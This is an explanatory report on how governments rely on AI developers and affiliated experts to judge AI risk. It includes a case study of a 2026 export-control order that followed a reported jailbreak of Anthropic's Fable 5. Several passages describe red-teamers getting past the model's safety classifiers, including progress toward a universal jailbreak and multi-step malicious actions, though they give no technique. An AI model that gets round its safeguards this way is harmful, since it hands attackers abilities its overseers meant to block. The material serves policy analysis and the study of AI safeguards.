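# How governments rely on AI developers and their experts to judge AI risk

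## How governments learn about AI risk, and what a risk estimate is

Governments rely mostly on the companies that build advanced AI, and on experts with links to those companies, to judge its dangers. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An affiliated expert is an adviser who is not on a developer's staff but has ties to one through past work, shares, funding or contracts. An official who wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a hospital's computers usually has to ask the developer or an affiliated expert. These people know the technology, but few are trained to turn that knowledge into estimates of how likely and how large a harm would be, and many stand to gain or lose depending on the answer.

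Governments depend on developers to judge AI risk because developers control both the models and the test results. Before release, nobody outside can run a model without the developer's permission, and the developer decides which of its own test results to publish. Most of the people who could interpret those results also work in industry, partly because regulators cannot match private pay, as von Knebel notes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Quebec AI institute Mila. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, argues that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know so much more than they do.

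Governments have some expertise of their own. In April 2026, officials in Washington were alarmed by Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can quickly find and exploit security flaws, and the White House turned to National Security Agency hackers for help assessing the danger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But federal agencies still needed the companies to give them access to such models, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that the firms and agencies were still working on that access.

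### The channels of advice

Advice reaches governments by five main routes:

- Companies brief officials in private. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on their new models, Axios reported.
- Developers sign testing agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), joining OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre MeriTalk dates to August 2024. (The centre, now called CAISSI, was the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and CAISI by May 2026.)
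- Leaders appoint advisory councils. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named 13 first members, among them Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, counted one university scientist in the group.
- Governments hire people from the companies, or borrow them. At Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The US personnel office, OPM, lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among the partners of its Tech Force, a programme that brings technologists into federal agencies for a limited term.
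- Agencies hold public consultations. Many companies sent comments when the US standards institute NIST drew up its AI Risk Management Framework, an interviewee told Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024).

The consultation is the only one of the five that normally leaves a record outsiders can read and dispute. A classified briefing gives them nothing to read, and testing is not much more open. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

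Each route also has its own weakness. A council is cheap and quick to set up, but whoever picks the members strongly influences the advice. For example, von Knebel cites the European Union's expert group on AI ethics, which had four ethicists among its 52 members and dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. Consultations are open to everyone but favour those who can afford to write long technical submissions.

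### The parts of a risk estimate

Much of what officials hear through these channels falls short of an estimate. In the same month as the company briefings, members of the House committee watched a demonstration of jailbroken models, which are models manipulated into doing what their safeguards are meant to prevent. Axios reported that Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that the easy availability of such tools "increases the probability that the wrong person gets it", but he did not say by how much in the quoted remark. In March, Anthropic had privately warned senior officials that Mythos would make massive cyberattacks more likely in 2026, according to an Axios report retold in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Big Tech Knows New AI Models Ripe For Cyberattacks*. That warning, as reported, was somewhat more specific because it included a kind of harm and a year. An official deciding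 how to respond would still want to know how likely such attacks were before, how much more likely they had become, and what counts as massive.

A risk estimate describes a harm scenario and gives its probability over a defined period, its severity, and a range of uncertainty for both figures. Here is an invented example: "The chance that criminals shut down the computers of a large US hospital group for more than a week during 2027 is 4%, plausibly 1% to 10%. Such a shutdown would cost $200 million to $1 billion." Risk quantification refers to the methods used to produce and test these numbers.

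Leaving out any part of a risk estimate can make the rest useless. Without a time period, 4% could mean 4% a year or 4% a century. An estimate should also state severity and probability separately, because multiplying them into one expected loss hides the difference between a frequent nuisance and a catastrophe. A 50% yearly chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing $50 billion both come to an expected loss of $5 million a year. The second is a tail risk, meaning a rare event that would cause very large harm, and most worries about frontier AI are about tail risks.

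Developers' tests mostly support statements about what a model can do, such as find a flaw in a web browser or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. A government needs something closer to an estimate that this ability raises the yearly chance of a particular harm from *a* to *b*. Deriving that estimate from a test result takes knowledge that the test does not contain.

Some simple arithmetic makes the gap visible. Suppose attackers make *n* separate attempts on hospitals in a year and each succeeds with probability *s*. The chance of at least one success is then

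1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

With 20 attempts a year and a success rate of one in 1,000, the yearly risk is about 2%. Suppose a developer finds that its model doubles an attacker's chance of success. An increase in the chance of success, or in the damage done, that comes from using AI is called uplift. If nothing else changes, the yearly risk rises to 3.9%. If the model also leads new people to try, and attempts double to 40, the risk rises to 7.7%. But if the hospitals use the same model to find and fix their own weak points, and the success rate falls to one in 2,000, the risk with 40 attempts a year is about 2%, the same as it was originally.

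So one test result fits three different answers, and the developer's engineers may have no special knowledge of which is right. Police and intelligence services track the number and aims of attackers, and hospital security staff know the defences. The starting figure *a*, the base rate, has to come from records of past incidents, which insurers and government agencies keep. Even the doubling is unreliable if the developer measured it on a practice target that nobody was defending. The formula also treats attempts as independent, which is wrong when forty gangs have the same tool and the same newly found flaw.

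In policy debates, the difference between *b* and *a* is called the marginal risk, and some people want governments to know it before they regulate. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that new AI rules should wait until AI's marginal risks over existing computer systems are understood. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Casado among others and objects that too high a standard of evidence can block rules that would produce the evidence, such as duties to document and disclose. The objection seems right about disclosure rules, which do little harm if the risk turns out to be small. It is weaker for a measure such as banning a model, because the case for a ban depends mostly on the size of *b* − *a*.

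### How to tell a good forecaster from a bad one

A precise risk estimate can still be worthless. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability should occur.

Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance that each of ten unrelated events will happen within the year. The first gives every event a 10% chance, the second 50%, and the third 1%. By the end of the year, one of the ten has happened. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of the squared gaps between each forecast and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a perfect score is 0.

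| Forecast for every event | Squared gap, the event that happened | Squared gap, each of the other nine | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.098 |

The 10% forecaster scores best, as a well-calibrated forecaster should, but the 1% forecaster comes close despite understating the risk tenfold. If none of the ten events had happened, the 1% forecaster would have scored best, and there is a 35% chance of that even when 10% is the right figure for every event. Ten forecasts are enough to identify someone who says 50% for everything, but not to reliably identify someone who underestimates the risk of rare events, which is the error a government should fear most in this field.

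Forecasting skill also involves more than calibration. Someone who had given 90% to the event that happened and 1% to each of the other nine would have scored about 0.001, far better than the calibrated forecaster who gave all ten the same probability.

The problem is much worse for tail risks, because a record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was lost on its tenth in 1986. If every launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the probability of nine successes in a row would still have been 39%.

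Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that putting a probability on the risk from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions." This is a serious objection to a bare percentage for an unprecedented event. It is weaker against an estimate like the hospital one, because past data exist for several of the inputs. Forecasters can also be scored on short-range questions before anyone relies on them for long-range ones. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing probabilities from experts and combining them, can use these scores, but a good record on next year's questions does not guarantee a good one on catastrophes.

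### Conflict of interest, honest bias and capture

People often run three complaints about industry advice together, and they call for different remedies.

A conflict of interest is a stake that could bend an adviser's judgement, whether or not it does. The Tech Force is a clear case. According to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), its recruits include technology company employees on unpaid leave of one to two years, many of whom hold company stock that vests, or becomes theirs, in stages. The Office concluded that letting previously earned stock vest during government service does not on its face break the law on outside pay for federal employees, as reported in the Office of Government Ethics' *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026). Ethics lawyers were sceptical. One of them, Cynthia Brown, asked in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government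 to hire technologists* (2026) why the government was hiring people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer". In Rogelberg's *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (2026), Scott Kupor, who runs the personnel office, did not dismiss the risk but thought it worth taking, and said the office would keep former company staff away from purchasing decisions. The Tech Force exists to modernize government systems, not to judge AI risk, but if an agency asked one of its engineers how dangerous an employer's new model was, the engineer would have a conflict of interest even if the answer was honest.

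The evidence is mixed on whether such conflicts usually bias judgement. Von Knebel reports studies in which industry preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, which would reward independence. But the same brief also reports that commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to industry in their last year in office.

Experts can be honestly biased without having a stake in the outcome. A researcher who has spent ten years making models more capable may believe the dangers are remote or overwhelming, and either view is partly shaped by the people around them. Firms can also benefit from bias without creating it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can support people who already sincerely share its commitments, so it doesn't need to pay anyone to change their mind. Disclosure rules do not catch this kind of bias, because there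 may be nothing to disclose.

Self-interest can also lead developers to emphasise risk. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also an advertisement for it. The same staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to bear the cost too.

Regulatory capture is the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a very broad definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which can include special interests' influence on any form of state intervention. Wei and colleagues require both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that caused it. Their definition excludes bad rules that officials devised without industry influence, as well as good rules that a company requested. Under this definition, an adviser's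 shares are not enough to establish capture. The form that matters most for risk estimates is what von Knebel calls information capture, in which companies overwhelm a regulator with complex material or share only selected information.

### Evidence on industry influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at US advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with policy specialists in Europe, one of them British. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

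| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | steering which problems and measures policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | shaping research through money, computing power and posts | 10 |
| Information management | withholding or selecting what outsiders learn | 9 |
| Status | deference to technical expertise and social standing | 7 |
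| Media capture | influence through the press | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. A majority feared that rules would be too weak or absent, while only three talked about companies using regulation to shut out competitors, the classic theory of capture. The counts measure how often a subject came up, not how strong the influence was, and the table shown on screen will have prompted some of the answers. The sample was also small and partly one of convenience, and the interviews took place when the United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI.

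In those interviews, the former staffer said companies like to fight over technical details. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, where the other side knows the numbers better and can always produce more of them.

Later work has relied on public material. For *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues reviewed news articles and identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", the term used in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can show that a tactic exists, but it is a poor guide to how common the tactic is, since reporters pick the stories that look worst.

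*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others had sent to US agencies in 40 consultations on AI, using language models to extract every source the commenters cited. It found no sign that companies were flooding regulators with technical evidence. At equal length, comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

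The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but again found no reliable difference. Self-citation was common in every group, though 38 commenters, 5% of the total, produced 55% of it. Of those 38, 10 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups.

This counts against the idea that industry gains influence by flooding officials with citations, at least in this channel, but it is little evidence about the other four. Tran and colleagues point out that their study could not measure any citation's effect on a regulator, and that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. A developer's most important evidence about risk is also its unpublished test results, and a company that withholds them will have few citations. A low count is therefore what we would expect from information management too.

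*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an influential 2024 article by seventeen researchers, argued that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting highly committal policies. The researchers listed university affiliations, but Casper and colleagues found that five also had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded firms including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. A note added to the article in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without specifying which.

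None of this makes the article's argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues, who favour earlier regulation, were not neutral readers. But a legislator would have taken the article for the view of seventeen academics, and could not have learned from it that five of them were affiliated experts in the sense used here, with ties to companies that the rules might affect.

### Four questions to ask of any advice on risk

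The same questions apply whether the adviser is an AI company, a forecaster, a reactor engineer or an insurer.

1. Who supplied the judgement? The answer should separate those who ran the tests from those who interpreted them, and establish whether anyone involved knew about attackers and defences as well as models.
2. In what form did they state the risk? It may be a capability, a direction ("more likely"), a word such as "high", or a full estimate with scenario, period, probability, severity and uncertainty.
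3. What did they stand to gain or lose? Shares and salaries count, and so do future jobs, research funding and a public position that would be embarrassing to abandon. The stake can favour a high answer as easily as a low one.
4. Who could check it? Checking takes access to the model and the data, the skill to use them, and enough independence to publish an unwelcome result. A rival developer has the skill and lacks the independence; a university may have the independence and no access.

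## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use. Officials acted about a day after a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it.

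### Release, warning and shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

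Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials then grew worried about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos. They considered export controls but held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting described in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

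A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable on 9 June, and that the government did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic itself says it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us*.

Fable came out on Tuesday 9 June. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He called Bessent the same day. Herrera and Nolan's sources at Amazon said the subject came up by chance on a call about something else. But *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, Politico, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions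 who said the company was answering a government request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

Accounts of Friday differ too. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued with senior officials in three calls, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

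The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence rule for Mythos 5, so over 100 US companies and federal agencies could use the model again, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again the next day.

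In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and a share of its computing power. Most of these promises extended testing arrangements that were nearly two years old, and they were consistent with an executive order of 2 June that had set up voluntary testing before release.

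OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration. Two weeks earlier, one person familiar with the matter had told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime."

### Two accounts of the evidence

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable's safeguards. They disagree about how much it mattered.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Another official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic probably could not have fixed the problem within 90 minutes,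 since the new classifier arrived more than two weeks later.

Anthropic said at launch that some jailbreaks were likely and that no developer could yet prevent them all. Computer Weekly reported that AISI, Britain's testing institute, has found some way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Officials should therefore expect to hear of a jailbreak whether a model's safeguards are strong or weak, and the existence of one is almost no evidence of how strong the safeguards are. It is more useful to know how long the jailbreak took to find, how many kinds of task it unlocks and what the model then produces.

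Anthropic's defence was mostly about what the model produced. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. On 30 June it added that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which it had not mentioned on 12 June. It said that all eight other models it had tried on this task, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do it too.

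This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because a task that eight less capable models can all do is too easy to show what a stronger model might do with a harder one. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only routine defensive work and none of the hacking ability particular to Mythos. To confirm that, someone outside the company would have to try the jailbreak on harder targets, and no such test is public.

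Some outsiders backed Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the order seemed "way out of line" with what Amazon's researchers had found. She had read their report, though she got it from Anthropic. On 14 June, two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Because it came so soon, the letter is probably better evidence about how security professionals use these models than about this jailbreak.

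AISI's finding is harder to dismiss than Amazon's. On release day its red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote that the institute had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Within a few hours of access, his team had extracted malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026).

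Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak is consistent with AISI's result, because AISI had made progress toward one but had not found one. But Anthropic compared Fable with rival models only on the tasks in Amazon's report, and it described all the jailbreaks reported so far as minor. Malicious actions over several steps are not obviously minor. AISI also had no investment in Anthropic and no rival product. Its result was better evidence than Amazon's report that Fable's safeguards might fail, yet most reporting traces the order to Amazon.

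The NSA's contribution is less clear. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the agency and felt it had "proof". This could mean that NSA specialists reproduced the jailbreak, or only that they read the report and found it believable. No reliable account describes NSA tests of Fable 5 or their results, although the White House had asked the agency's hackers in April to help assess an earlier Mythos model.

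Officials may also have had a separate worry about China. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Albergotti reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) that officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If the suspicion was correct, it would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a hole in Fable's safeguards hardly matters for a model that has fewer safeguards by design and goes only to vetted users.

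### What Amazon and Anthropic had at stake

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public, so a scandal about its newest model was likely to cost Amazon money. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with cloud computing power and sells access to Fable through its own platform, and it loses business on both when the model is offline. Jassy therefore had reasons to keep quiet, or to raise the matter only with Anthropic.

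Amazon had other interests that favoured speaking up. It trains its own AI models and could gain customers if a rival's best product disappeared. It also sells cloud services to governments, which would not forgive a supplier for hiding a security problem. Amazon was one of the first members of Project Glasswing and has a great deal of software to defend, so it has a genuine reason to worry about anything that helps attackers.

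The investment was probably the largest of these stakes, which makes it hard to see the warning as an attack on a competitor. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan. This suggests that he was not singling out Anthropic. He could still have been sincere and misjudged how serious the danger was, and it is not known whether he expected export controls to follow. Outsiders can't judge the motives of the other five companies that called without knowing who they were.

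Anthropic had more to lose than Amazon, and nearly all its interests favoured calling the jailbreak minor. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, so a 1% fall would have erased almost $10 billion. It was trying to go public before OpenAI, and if this jailbreak justified a recall, a future one might too. Its position was also somewhat awkward, because it had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public and now needed officials to believe that a public version with safeguards was no riskier than its rivals' products.

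By late June Anthropic also had good reason to make peace with the administration. Bove noted that open hostility could get in the way of the share sale. In its 30 June announcement, Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had set off the order. But the claim comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to avoid conflict and made the claim on the day the government lifted the controls.

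The officials were not impartial either. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the order was linked to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A federal judge later found the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company unlawful (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), but that ruling does not show that the export order was retaliation.

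### What a risk estimate would have contained

A useful estimate would have started with who could use the jailbreak. Amazon has skilled researchers, and a technique that only they could find is less dangerous than one already circulating among criminals. The estimate would also have needed a specific harm, such as a break-in at a bank, and a period, here the time until Anthropic could block the technique. It could then have compared the chance of that harm with Fable online and with Fable offline but GPT-5.5 and the other models still available. The order could reduce the risk only by the difference between those two chances.

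The public record contains pieces of this:

| Part of the estimate | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do harm | military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern | not specified |
| What they could do | operate "a cyber weapon" | find a few minor, known flaws |
| Comparison with rival models | no other model reaches the level of Mythos | less capable models found the same flaws |
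| Probability and period | none published | none published |
| Size of the harm | none published | none published |

The comparison row shows that the two sides were partly addressing different questions. Officials compared the underlying model's full ability with that of its rivals, while Anthropic compared what had leaked through the safeguards. Both could be right. To connect the two comparisons, an estimate would have had to give the chance that someone could turn a narrow jailbreak into access to the full ability. AISI's work bears directly on that chance, but no official is known to have used the work to estimate it.

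The government says it did assess the risk. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reported. Lutnick also referred to an "evaluation of the diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Neither man said in these remarks how likely or how large the harm would be, and no evaluation has become public. A classified one may exist, but it would have been done in very little time, because the order came about a day after Jassy's call.

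Anthropic did not publish an estimate either. Its statement that Fable's safeguards made its risks "comparable to the risks of existing models" amounts to saying that the extra risk was close to zero, without a range of uncertainty. The nearest thing to a method came on 30 June, when the company proposed scoring every jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
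- breadth, or how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily other people can get hold of it.

Such scores would help officials tell a trivial jailbreak from a serious one, and Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score low on capability gain. But the scores would fall short of a risk estimate, because the criteria do not cover how many attackers are likely to try, how well their targets can defend themselves or how much damage would follow. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so companies that build or sell these models would be setting the standard for judging them.

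### The case for acting without an estimate

An official with a few hours to decide does not need a full estimate. A break-even calculation is enough. Let *p* be the extra chance per day of a major attack if the model stays online, *L* the loss from such an attack and *C* the daily cost of a shutdown. A shutdown is worthwhile when

*pL* > *C*

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would cost $20 billion and each day offline costs $10 million. The shutdown then makes sense if *p* is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000 per day. The official can act without knowing whether *p* is 0.1% or 1%, because both are above that threshold.

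On the Friday, a cautious official could reasonably have thought that *p* was high enough. By Anthropic's own account, the underlying model was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable had been public for three days, and a determined attacker could do a lot of damage before anyone finished a study. Officials could also reverse a shutdown, but nobody could undo the theft of a database. Publishing the reasons for the order might have pointed criminals towards the jailbreak.

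The same calculation shows where the case for the shutdown is weak. If attackers could do just as much with GPT-5.5, *p* is close to zero and even a huge *L* doesn't justify a shutdown. So the comparison with rival models was the first thing to check, and Anthropic had raised it with officials before the models went offline. The harm from the shutdown also includes attacks that defenders fail to prevent because they have lost the tool. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. The order also cut off the Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos to repair software before criminals could attack it.

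Acting first therefore seems defensible for a few days, while specialists try the jailbreak on rival models and harder targets. Keeping the controls for 18 days with no public account of the results is much harder to defend. A short-term order that officials could renew only with evidence would have kept most of the benefit of acting quickly.

Nolan reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that in the longer term the order could also discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic did promise to share more afterwards, but under the threat of another shutdown.

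### The legal basis and its critics

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

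The main objection is that Anthropic had not exported anything. A person using Fable sends it a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on a company's servers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

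The government can apply the "deemed export" rule to foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats releasing technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use a model probably doesn't count as a release, because the user never sees its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

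The government does have arguments. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might qualify, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. The department could also argue that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training its own system on the model's answers, a process called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

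The order's breadth is even harder to justify, because the regulation is about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The order applied to every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

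The choice of legal tool also affected who could check the evidence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler confirmed that an is-informed letter needs no sign-off from them and that this one had no interagency review. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties had already asked which technical evaluations the order was based on, who had prepared them and whether other public models had the same ability. In an August letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), five senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but asked how it would tell isolated jailbreaks from unacceptable risks and whether independent experts could take part in testing.

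## Government testing institutes in the United States and Britain

When Congress asked who had analysed the risk of Fable 5, the head of the export-control office said this was CAISI's job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger centre, says that CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, but that the results had little influence on the outcome. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

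The United States set up CAISI and Britain set up AISI so that officials would not have to rely on developers' claims about their own models. Neither institute has regulatory powers, but they differ greatly in funding and in how freely they publish.

| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | less than a third of AISI's | more than three times CAISSI's |
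| Head | acting director, who also runs NIST | interim director from the intelligence service GCHQ |
| Senior staff from developers | Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI |
| Access before release | voluntary | voluntary |
| Published since June 2026 | assessments of Chinese models in July, then a stop | findings on American and Chinese models |

The British figure is an inference from two comparisons that agree fairly well. CAISSI's allocation is about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer added a $10 million federal loan, spread over two years, to that allocation. This brings CAISSI's funding to about $15 million this year, and Transformer found that AISI had almost six times as much.

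A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISSI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that the House Appropriations Committee currently allows. Another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. The extra money and legal footing would not oblige developers or other agencies to act on the centre's findings.

### Access before release

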